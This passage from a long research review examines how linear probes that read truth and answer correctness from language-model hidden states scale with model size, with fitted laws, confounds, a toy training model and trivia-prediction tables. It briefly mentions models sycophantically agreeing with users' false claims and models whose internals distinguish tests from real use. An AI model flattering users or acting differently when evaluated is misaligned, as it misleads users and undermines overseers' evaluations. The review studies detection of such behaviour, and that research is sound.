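The probe needed about 16,000 labels to reach a measured error of 0.15, whereas the formula gives about 8,000. Across all 70 Qwen2.5 measurements, the measured error typically differs from the formula by 0.030, and by 0.115 at most.

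The halfway points given earlier, 8,200 labels for the smallest model and 240 for the largest, come from fitting each model separately. The label law, with its shared constant, gives 4,900 and 400, so it understates the improvement. Larger models also didn't always need fewer labels. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about twice as many as the 3-billion one, and the 32-billion model needed more than the 14-billion one. The label law therefore describes the family's general trend better than any individual model's results.

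### The single-layer linear probe

The all-layer probe is a poor test of whether truth lies along one direction in one layer, because it combines layers and picks the highest-scoring stretch of text. Wu and Wei's other probe is closer to the linear probes in the rest of this literature. It is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, taken from whichever of several depths works best. On Qwen2.5-7B, it has 3,584 weights, compared with 100,352 for the all-layer probe.

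The size law holds for this probe too. On Qwen2.5, α is 0.279, so each doubling multiplies the error by 0.82. The error falls more gradually as labels accumulate, and the label law needs an extra constant, g:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D·√N)^g)

Here B = 304 and g = 0.61. Because B is small, the linear probe gets halfway with far fewer labels than the all-layer probe. Because g is below 1, its progress then slows. Once little of the distance remains, halving it takes about three times as many labels, instead of twice as many. The number of labels needed to get halfway falls with each increase in model size, from about 1,800 for the smallest model to 15 for the largest. The figure of 15 is an extrapolation, because the smallest training set had 32 labels.

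| Family | Sizes tested | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error multiplier per doubling, all-layer probe | Error multiplier per doubling, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In four of the five families, the linear probe improves more with model size than the all-layer probe does. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC is 0.08 higher than the linear probe's on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. So a single hidden state contains nearly all of the readable information about truth in a large model, while much of it is spread over several layers or tokens in a small one. This is the study's most direct support for the claim that truth becomes more linearly readable as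 models grow.

A small neural network can detect nonlinear patterns that a linear probe misses. Training one on the same hidden states changed AUROC by −0.001 on average over 13 base models, with a spread of about 0.01. The network should have clearly beaten the linear probe on small models if they stored truth in a nonlinear form that became linear as models grew, so they probably don't.

The choice of layer also affects the measured trend. The best layer for the linear probe was 64% to 80% of the way through the network at every size of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, reading the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest. Researchers who always read the last layer would therefore overestimate the benefit of size.

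### Post-training, mixtures of experts and checkpoints

Wu and Wei ran the linear probe on 39 further models, including the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. With 100,000 labels, α was 0.30 for the post-trained models and 0.27 for the base models, so the trend with size was nearly the same. The post-trained models' errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times those of the corresponding base models. The number of labels needed fell by a larger factor, with B dropping from 281 to 16. Constants fitted to base models therefore do not carry over, and they overestimated the error in all 56 measurements on post-trained models.

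Post-training also lowered probe error in OLMo-3, and almost all of the reduction at a million labels came from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example responses. But the post-trained models Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had slightly higher errors than the trend for Qwen3.5 base models predicts at that size.

These gains seem to conflict with Vicidomini's result, in which post-training hardly changed the probe's AUROC. The token each probe read may explain the difference. Vicidomini read the full stop at the end of a bare statement, while Wu and Wei presented each statement as a chat message and read the token just before the reply would begin. Post-training heavily trains a model to prepare a reply at that point, so it may move information about truth there without making the model better at telling true from false.

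Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the law could be applied to either their total or their active parameter count. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, had an error of 0.044. The Qwen3.5 line gives 0.028 for the total count and 0.089 for the active count, and it reaches 0.044 at about 13 billion parameters. A Gemma-4 model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, behaved like a dense model with about 15 billion. On a log scale, both equivalent dense sizes are closer to the total count than to the active count. Parameters that are idle on a given token therefore seem to help lower the error, though two models are limited evidence.

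Training length matters as well as size. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 at intermediate points of its pretraining, using a million labels.

| Point in pretraining | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (10,000 and 15,000 steps) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher probe error than the finished 7-billion-parameter model. The later stages of pretraining lowered the 7-billion model's error about as much as tripling its size would have, judging by its family's slope. A scaling law based only on size therefore holds only among models with similar training, which may be one reason the slopes differ between families.

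### Larger models know more facts

If larger models know more of the facts in the test set, the probe's error will fall even if the truth signal for known facts is equally clear at every size.

Larger models have more factual knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to that point. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in Gemma3-1B to 23% in Gemma3-27B. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics. A formula using only model size and the amount of published work on the topic explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy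 on rare facts rises in step with the logarithm of model size. This difference in knowledge is a serious concern for the Truth dataset, which includes many obscure subjects.

A simplified calculation shows how far knowledge alone could go. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, the probe ranks statements about known facts perfectly, and all other statements get the same score in the middle. A true and a false statement then tie only when the model knows neither fact. This happens with probability (1 − k)², and ties count half, so

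E = (1 − k)² / 2

An error of 0.18 corresponds to knowing 40% of the facts, and an error of 0.056 to knowing 67%. That increase in knowledge would reproduce the whole fall in error across Qwen2.5 without any change in how clearly the models represent what they know. It is smaller than the increase Calderon and colleagues measured. A model with half a billion parameters can often guess a fact from a name, for example that a film called *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* is in Hindi, so 40% is more plausible than it looks.

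The saving in labels is harder to explain in this way. In the same simplified picture, unknown facts contribute nothing to the difference between the average true and average false hidden state, so that difference is proportional to k. The number of labels needed to find it against constant noise is then proportional to 1/k². Raising k from 40% to 67% would cut the labels by a factor of about three, but the measured factor is about 34 for the all-layer probe and more than 100 for the linear one. The label counts therefore give better evidence than the floors do that the signal itself becomes clearer. They don't prove it, because models learn some facts more firmly than others, and the signal may be stronger for those facts.

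Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset partly controls for knowledge. It uses the same facts, but now a user asserts them and the assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect when the claim is false. The researchers kept only pairs for which the post-trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted the true statement and rejected the false one, assuming that larger models would know these facts too. The curve was steeper than for the same probe on the Truth dataset, with α at 0.41 compared with 0.22, whereas it should have been flatter if growing knowledge caused the whole trend.

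The filter may not have selected only known facts, which would weaken this evidence. Only about 12% of the pairs passed, and random guessing on each statement would have passed 25%, so luck could account for many of the passes. The smallest model's probe error on the filtered facts was about 0.15, not much below the 0.18 on the full set. If many of the "known" facts were lucky guesses, the larger models could still have had lower probe error because they actually knew those facts.

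The harmful-request task involves no obscure facts, and its α is also 0.41. Something other than knowing more facts must therefore reduce probe error on this task as models grow, and better understanding of language would be enough to explain it.

A cleaner test would hold knowledge fixed. Cooney partly did this by testing each model only on questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and detection accuracy was still between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. But the questions differed between models, so the more capable models may have been tested on harder ones.

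To tell whether probe error falls because larger models know more or because their truth signals are easier to read, researchers would need a set of facts that every model in a family knows. They could check this by asking each question in several wordings and correcting for lucky guesses. Probes trained and tested only on those facts should have lower error in larger models if the signal becomes clearer, and similar error at every size if the earlier trend came from knowledge. It would also help to identify statements a model has no basis for judging, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a scheme that classes statements as true, false or neither relative to what the particular model knows. The set would also have to control for familiar wording, since *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that truth signals depend on how closely a statement resembles the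 model's training text. The existing Truth dataset allows a rough first version of this test. If the trend came only from knowledge, it should be much weaker for the most famous subjects, which even small models tend to know.

### Larger models have wider hidden states

The hidden state in Qwen2.5 grows from 896 entries in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest, so the error could fall simply because the linear probe has more weights.

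Two findings count against the idea that probes have lower error on larger models because they have more weights. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters both have activation vectors with 5,120 entries, so a linear probe has the same number of weights on each, but its error was at least a tenth lower on the larger model. Extra weights also normally increase the number of labels a probe needs, whereas probes on larger models needed fewer.

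Width may still matter because a wider hidden state has room for more features with less overlap, which could make truth easier to pick out. Wu and Wei replaced the square root of the parameter count with width in the label law for the all-layer probe, and the fit was almost as good. Width predicted the error of a left-out model on the Truth dataset slightly better than parameter count did. Width and parameter count grow together in nearly all of these models, so the data cannot separate their effects.

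Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a standard check on what a probe can learn by itself. Each word gets a random label, which the probe has to learn. If it does nearly as well as on the real task, its score on the real task is little evidence about the model. Wu and Wei did not run this control. Their paired statements and unseen relations remove many of the probe's chances to memorise words, but they do not measure how its ability to memorise changes with width.

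Li and Kim (2026) used a related check in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They fitted difference-of-means probes to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and counted a probe as successful only if it clearly beat probes fitted to shuffled labels. Repeating this comparison at every size would show whether random labels also become easier to fit in wider models. Another advantage of using grammar is that a probe's success does not depend on rare facts.

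### Smooth trend or sudden emergence

Probes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model were already far above chance on the Truth dataset, and the average error fell gradually as model size increased. This differs from what researchers often call emergence, where small models lack an ability and larger ones suddenly have it. Other properties that probes can read may follow similar curves. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a power law for signals that distinguish tests from real use, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

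However, the law cannot hold at every size. Extended downwards, the Qwen2.5 curve reaches an error of 0.5 at about 4 million parameters. Even an uninformative probe does no worse than that, so the curve must bend somewhere below the tested range. The signal might first appear suddenly at those smaller sizes, and these data would not show it.

A gradual change inside a model can also produce a sudden change in a measurement such as probe accuracy. In the earlier algebra, if the ratio of the truth component u to the association component v rises from 0.8 to 1.25, the cosine between the plain and negated truth directions rises from −0.22 to 0.22. A probe trained on plain statements then switches from ranking most negated statements backwards to ranking most of them correctly. The shared direction that Marks and Tegmark found only in their largest model could have appeared this way.

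A smooth average can also hide many sudden changes. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well models of up to 6 billion parameters predicted individual tokens across more than 100 training runs. The error on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. Tokens differed mainly in when the drop came, with many drops early in training and progressively fewer later. Together, these drops reproduced the smooth power law in the average error. The same held when the researchers plotted error against model size.

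Probe error could be an average of this kind. The formula E = (1 − k)² / 2 assumes that the model either knows a fact or doesn't, yet E falls smoothly as k rises. Overall probe error could follow a power law even if each relation, such as spouse or original language, becomes readable rather abruptly at its own model size. Separate curves for each test relation would help settle this, but with only seven model sizes, most at least twice as large as the one before, a sharp jump would be hard to tell from a steep slope.

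## Why truth might become linear: a toy model and its training dynamics

A truth direction has to come from training. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, four kinds of probe reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on simple statements about animals. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. Yet pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token, using text that isn't labeled as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why next-token prediction could still produce a linear truth signal, and shows how in a small network.

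### Why tracking truth helps prediction

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects that the first statement is false can therefore better predict the second.

The evidence from real text is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked whether the article presents each event as having happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate report that a ceasefire did not take place also contains a "false" event, so the clustering may only show that some articles contain many denials.

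In the toy data, each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the data generator picks both at random.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 512 attributes. A network that has memorised the facts but ignores truth gives Tokyo a probability of 0.80 whenever the second subject is Japan. A network that tracks truth gives Tokyo more than 0.99 after "France Paris Japan" but only 1/512 after "France Rome Japan". With very many attributes, tracking truth lowers the average prediction loss on the last token by

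H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

A network gains less by tracking falsehoods when they are rarer. The saving is one bit when half the examples are false and 0.08 bits when only 1% are.

### How the network makes truth linear

The network has a single attention layer and no feed-forward network. In its simplest version, attention averages over all tokens so far, and training changes only what each token contributes to that average. Each subject x has its own input direction e(x), and each attribute y has an output direction u(y) that raises the score of y as the next token. These directions are all at right angles. After training, the contributions look like this:

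- subject x adds β₁ · u(correct attribute of x) − α₁ · e(x)
- attribute y adds α₂ · e(subject that y belongs to) − β₂ · u(y)

The four constants are positive. The subject adds a prediction of its attribute, and the attribute that actually follows subtracts itself. If the statement is true, the two contributions at least partly cancel. If it is false, they do not, and the squared length of their sum is greater by

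2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂

Two facts are enough to see the effect. Let France go with Paris and Italy with Rome, and set all four constants to 1.

| Statement | Sum of the two contributions | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| France Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Italy Rome | 0 | 0 |
| France Rome | −e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome) | 4 |
| Italy Paris | e(France) − e(Italy) − u(Paris) + u(Rome) | 4 |

A linear probe cannot use this difference yet. The true sums are both zero, and the two false sums point in opposite directions and average to zero, so no weighted sum can score both true statements above both false ones.

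Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, solves this problem. At the attribute, the hidden state also contains the attribute's own input direction and a marker for its position, each of length 1. Attention averages the two contributions, which halves their sum. The state then has length √2 for a true statement and √3 for a false one. Dividing by the length leaves the position marker at 0.71 in true statements and 0.58 in false ones, so a probe can separate them using that component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that networks with this structure have a linear separator with normalisation but not without it.

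The same rescaling improves prediction. The state is shorter after a true statement, so normalisation scales it up more and the network becomes more confident. After "France Rome Japan", the leftover prediction of Paris is also as strong as the prediction of Tokyo, which spreads the probability further.

### Facts first, truth later

The mathematics also suggests an order of learning. In a version without position markers, three large training steps produce the whole structure. The first makes each subject predict its attribute, and the second adds the −e(x) term. The third, taken on the last token of the sequence, gives the attributes their contributions. By then, the first subject's prediction of Paris interferes when the network needs to predict Tokyo, so this step makes the attribute Paris cancel that prediction. The truth signal is partly a by-product of this cancellation, which can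 happen only after the network has learned the facts.

With attention fixed, the truth signal appears even if every training statement is true, which is awkward for the hypothesis. But when the network had to learn where to attend and was trained on only true statements, it learned to ignore the first statement, and no signal appeared. Clustered falsehoods may therefore matter mainly because they train the network to keep attending to the first statement.

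For the main experiment, the researchers trained every part of a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with ρ at 0.99 and 128 examples per batch. It passed through two phases:

1. **Memorisation.** Within the first 1,000 batches, the network gave the correct attribute a probability near 1, even in false examples.
2. **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, true and false examples abruptly became linearly separable. At about the same time, the network stopped expecting the correct attribute after a false statement.

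Making false examples rarer delayed the second phase, as one would expect from the smaller reduction in loss, but the phase still occurred when only one example in a thousand was false.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers with feed-forward networks on English sentences from CounterFact, a set of simple facts and altered versions. They paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. Again, the models memorised first and separated true from false later. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment cannot show why one direction would separate true from false across many topics.

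### Tests on pretrained models

The researchers next looked for similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable when the test sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. The hypothesis implies such a drop, but a general tendency to continue whatever pattern the context sets would also cause one.

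They also shifted the hidden states at layer 11 by three times the difference between the means for true and false sentences. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects what the model predicts, but this result doesn't show how training produced the direction.

The closest test of the two phases used checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B. Each input joined four statements, and the first three, which served as context, were either all true or all false. The researchers recorded how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a probe identified whether the context was true. They also used the difference in entropy to measure how much more uncertain the model was after false context than after true context.

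| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases here, but note that the probe improves before memorisation levels off. The probe figures give little support for a delay, since truth became readable roughly as fast as the model learned facts. By step 20,000, the model completed three quarters as many facts as it did at the end of training, and the probe had made about three quarters of its eventual gain over chance. The researchers suggest that continual exposure to new facts could blur the two phases, but if so, the average can't be used to confirm them either. Separate curves for facts learned early and late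 would be more informative.

Other evidence points to an early start. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, cites a finding by Qian and colleagues that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pretraining. Pythia also differs from the toy network in mechanism. The separation built up gradually over many layers, and normalisation did not seem to create it.

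### Other explanations of the same probe results

In the toy data, the true attribute is the one that most often follows its subject. A probe that detected how surprising the attribute was would therefore succeed just as well as one that detected truth, and the network's mechanism is in effect a surprise detector. Real models' hidden states carry similar information. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a linear regression recovered a text's average log-probability from them moderately well. Text probability cannot explain every result in large models, since Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text did worse than chance where likelihood and truth conflict. But the toy model cannot separate truth from text probability.

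Another possibility is that the signal tracks common belief. If most sources repeated a misconception, the toy network would memorise it and treat the correct statement as false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction in real models. It gave OLMo-3 checkpoints labelled examples that were obviously true or false, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance jumped up and down between checkpoints, as if the models kept switching between answering according to what is true and what sounds true. The test measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states also changed.

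Probes might also pick up wording. Some earlier accounts assumed that true and false text differ in style, as an encyclopedia differs from a forum post. The toy data has no such differences, so a truth signal can form without them, although real models may still use them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well wording alone predicts truth on Marks and Tegmark's statements. Classifiers using only short word sequences were near chance on most sets. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, such a classifier got every answer wrong. The published probes got 7% right at 13 billion parameters, almost as bad as the wording classifier, and 55% at 70 billion, barely better than guessing.

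*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that truth signals depend on resemblance to training text. That dependence is harder to exclude in the toy model, because each fact in its data has only one wording and the network never has to recognise a fact in another form.

### What this implies about model size

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly varied training time and data, but in one set of runs they varied the width of the one-layer network. The table gives the final AUROC for truth, read at the second subject.

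| Facts to memorise | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Ravfogel and colleagues found that no signal appeared below a minimum width and that widths beyond 128 brought no gain. The narrowest network may have failed even to memorise the facts. Extra width helped more when there were more facts to store.

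Network depth affected where the truth signal appeared. In the one-layer networks, truth was barely readable at the end of the first statement, with AUROCs of 0.62 or less. In four of five three-layer runs, the network computed truth there first and then copied it to the next subject. Most studies of real models look for the signal at the end of a statement, so they may miss one that a shallow model computes only at the point of use.

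Extending this account to large language models is an inference. A larger model would memorise more facts from the same text, and more firmly, so it could compare more statements with a definite expectation. In the two-fact example, doubling the four constants leaves the position marker at 0.71 in true statements but lowers it to 0.41 in false ones. Firmer memories would therefore make the signal clearer, which could also help explain why Wu and Wei's probes needed fewer labels on larger models.

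If this is right, truth should be easier to read for facts the model knows. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that a single truth direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs about common facts the model could reproduce, and 0.792 on 250 CounterFact pairs, where the model reproduced only about a third of the facts sampled. The two sets also differ in topic, so knowledge may not account for the whole gap. More training should also partly make up for smaller size, as it did in Wu and Wei's OLMo-3 checkpoints.

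Probe error falls smoothly as model size increases. This smooth fall could be an average of many abrupt changes like the toy network's, but if so, it does not specifically support this mechanism.

Negation is a more serious problem for the toy model. The network detects whether an attribute matches its subject, which is the association component v in the earlier algebra, not the truth component u. This explains the probes that get negated statements backwards, but the shared direction found in larger or newer models requires a further step that combines the match with the word "not".

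A single truth signal is also too simple to describe real models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found some directions that track truth across many domains and others that do so in only one or a few. The probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and fiction, but failed on lies told to please a user.

Size could also help in a way the toy model leaves out. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. Across their wider set of tests, the larger OLMo-3 model relied on shallow patterns less often than the smaller one, though it still had sudden lapses. On one arithmetic test, its accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back within about 40 billion tokens of training. Researchers who compare two model sizes at one checkpoint each could therefore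 mistake a temporary lapse for an effect of size.

Researchers could test the co-occurrence explanation directly by training models of several sizes on the same facts and the same number of falsehoods, once with the falsehoods clustered and once with them scattered at random. If clustering drives the truth signal, the signal should be weaker at every size when the falsehoods are scattered. If the probes are only detecting improbable text, scattering them should make little difference.

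## Predicting a model's own right and wrong answers

The probes described so far judged statements that researchers already knew to be true or false. People using a model more often want to know whether its answer is correct. Probes can predict this too, sometimes before the model starts answering. It is harder to show that they predict it better for larger models, because each model produces a different set of right and wrong answers.

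### Labels that change with the model

A larger model gets more questions right, and that alone can raise or lower a probe's AUROC. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions that are easy for it right, and 30% of the hard ones. A probe detects only whether a question is easy or hard, scoring every easy question 0.9 and every hard one 0.3. Three such models each answer the same 100 questions and differ only in how many of them are easy for the model.

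| Model | Easy questions | Right answers (easy + hard) | Wrong answers (easy + hard) | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 9 + 27 | 1 + 63 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 50 | 45 + 15 | 5 + 35 | 0.81 |
| Large | 90 | 81 + 3 | 9 + 7 | 0.70 |

For the medium model there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them and ties in 750, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81. The large model has a lower AUROC because more than half of its errors are on easy questions, where the probe gives right and wrong answers the same score. AUROC therefore rises from the small model to the medium one and then falls, even though a score of 0.9 means the same thing in all three models. A researcher who tested only two of these sizes could conclude that the signal improves with size or that it gets worse, depending on which two they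 chose.

Some errors are also harder to detect than others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B got birth years wrong, the errors with the highest probe scores were often near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne. If a larger model's remaining errors are mostly near misses, they will be harder to detect than a small model's wild guesses. Some models also replied "I don't know" despite instructions to answer. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, and the probe gave them very low scores. If a model often replies this way, the probe's AUROC rises because these errors are easy to detect.

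### Trivia questions, before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like P(IK), their difference-of-means probe predicts whether a model will answer correctly before it answers. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia. They used 10,000 of them to choose a layer for each model and the rest to fit and test the probe's direction.

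They then applied the same direction to five other sets of questions. Notable People covers birth years, Cities covers which country a city is in, and Medals covers which country won a given Olympic event. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. All five require free-form answers, so lucky guesses are rare.

For the first baseline, the researchers used a separate OpenAI text-embedding model to turn each question into a list of 3,072 numbers, then trained a logistic regression to predict from these whether the tested model would answer correctly. This baseline has no access to the tested model's hidden states. For the second, they asked the tested model, before it answered, for the percentage chance that it would be right. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

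| Model | Method | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| | Question text | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.623 | 0.558 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| | Question text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
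| | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.913 | 0.665 | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| | Question text | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.400 | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.758 | 0.517 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Probe | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| | Question text | 0.790 | 0.709 | 0.663 | 0.337 | 0.601 | 0.576 |
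| | Stated confidence | 0.619 | 0.605 | 0.577 | 0.499 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Mistral-7B | Probe | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| | Question text | 0.846 | 0.673 | 0.710 | 0.493 | 0.638 | 0.559 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.617 | 0.558 | 0.525 |
| Ministral-8B | Probe | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| | Question text | 0.789 | 0.623 | 0.682 | 0.454 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
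| | Stated confidence | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.577 |

On TriviaQA, a baseline using only the question text predicted correct answers better than the probe for every model except the 70B one. A stronger text baseline using boosted decision trees scored 0.834 to 0.898 and beat the probe on all six models. The probe's high accuracy on familiar questions is therefore poor evidence that it detects anything specific to the model, because the text alone is enough to predict which kinds of trivia are hard.

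The transfer results are better evidence. The probe beat the text baseline on People, Cities and arithmetic for all six models, and on Medals for all but Qwen2.5-7B. The text baseline had presumably learned which trivia topics are hard, which helped little with birth years or sums. The boosted trees mostly transferred even worse than the logistic regression.

The probe also beat stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions were all with Llama models. Stated confidence was barely ahead for the 8B model on GSM8K, but clearly ahead for the 70B model on GSM8K (0.598 against 0.499) and arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835). Several of the stated-confidence scores are almost exactly 0.5, which is what a model gets if it writes the same percentage for nearly every question.

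### What the 70B model adds

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues concluded that the signal is strongest and most consistent in their largest model, which has 70B parameters. Its clearest advantage is on Medals, where the probe reached 0.770, compared with at most 0.680 for the other five models. It was also the only model on which the probe beat the better baseline on Medals by more than 0.1. When the researchers trained a direction on each set of questions and tested it on all the others, the 70B model had the most combinations that transferred well.

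Larger models also needed fewer examples, even though a more accurate model makes fewer errors in a sample of 160 questions. A difference of means needs an average for each class, so fewer errors leave less data for estimating the average of the wrong answers. The researchers repeated each training size ten times with different samples, so a lucky draw is unlikely to explain the result.

The size claim nevertheless rests on only two pairs of models, because the third pair, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B, are nearly the same size. Both remaining pairs also differ in more than size. The 70B Llama is a later release with instruction training, while the 8B Llama has no "Instruct" label in its name. The 32B Qwen model had extra training on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

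| Change in the probe's AUROC | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 70B | +0.022 | −0.014 | +0.148 | −0.023 | +0.090 | −0.035 |
| Qwen, 7B to 32B | −0.023 | +0.025 | +0.037 | +0.010 | +0.052 | −0.049 |

In both pairs, the larger model scored higher on Cities and Medals but lower on GSM8K. The largest gain, for Llama on Cities, is in large part due to the 8B model's unusually low score. Mistral-7B scored 0.880 there, the same as the 70B model. On Medals, the four smallest models scored from 0.586 to 0.680, a spread about as wide as the gain from 8B to 70B.

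The choice of layer also matters. The researchers used the layer that worked best on TriviaQA, which was layer 76 of 80 in the 70B model. They also published scores using the best layer for each test set except People. With those layers, the 70B model beat the 8B model on all five sets, and its arithmetic score rose to 0.979, compared with 0.901 for the 8B model. Picking the layer by its test score inflates both models' scores, but the results suggest that the 70B model lost to the 8B model on arithmetic and GSM8K partly because of a poor choice of layer.

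Stated confidence doesn't change any more regularly with model size. It improved on all six sets from the 8B to the 70B Llama, but got worse on five of the six from the 7B to the 32B Qwen. Differences in post-training could easily explain both changes.

On GSM8K, the trivia direction was close to useless for every model, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601. More training questions did not help. The same direction worked well on simple sums, so numbers are not the obstacle. GSM8K's word problems require several steps, and the example answers in the prompt gave the final number without working. With this prompt, the models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. The hidden state at the end of the question may contain little information about whether the model will answer correctly, because the model has barely begun the calculation.

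The researchers also used the directions as classifiers. The trivia direction had an accuracy of 0.50 on GSM8K for every model, which is chance, but a direction fitted to GSM8K itself reached 0.65 to 0.67. Predicting success on word problems therefore takes a different direction from predicting success on trivia. The GSM8K direction's accuracy was 0.670 for the 8B Llama and 0.671 for the 70B one, so it shows no sign of a size trend either.

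### Reasoning at several sizes of one family

Two studies of mathematical reasoning compared models within the Qwen3 family, which removes some of these differences in training. Both used small neural networks to read the model's hidden states during or after its work, so they did not test linear readability or prediction before the model starts.

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) interrupted models partway through a solution and had them ask a question about their own reasoning. A probe read the last layer's hidden state before and after the question and predicted how often the model would reach the right answer if it carried on. According to the main text, the probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

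A Brier score depends on the model's error rate as well as on the probe. If a model is right a fraction a of the time, and the score for every answer is simply a, the Brier score is

a(1 − a)

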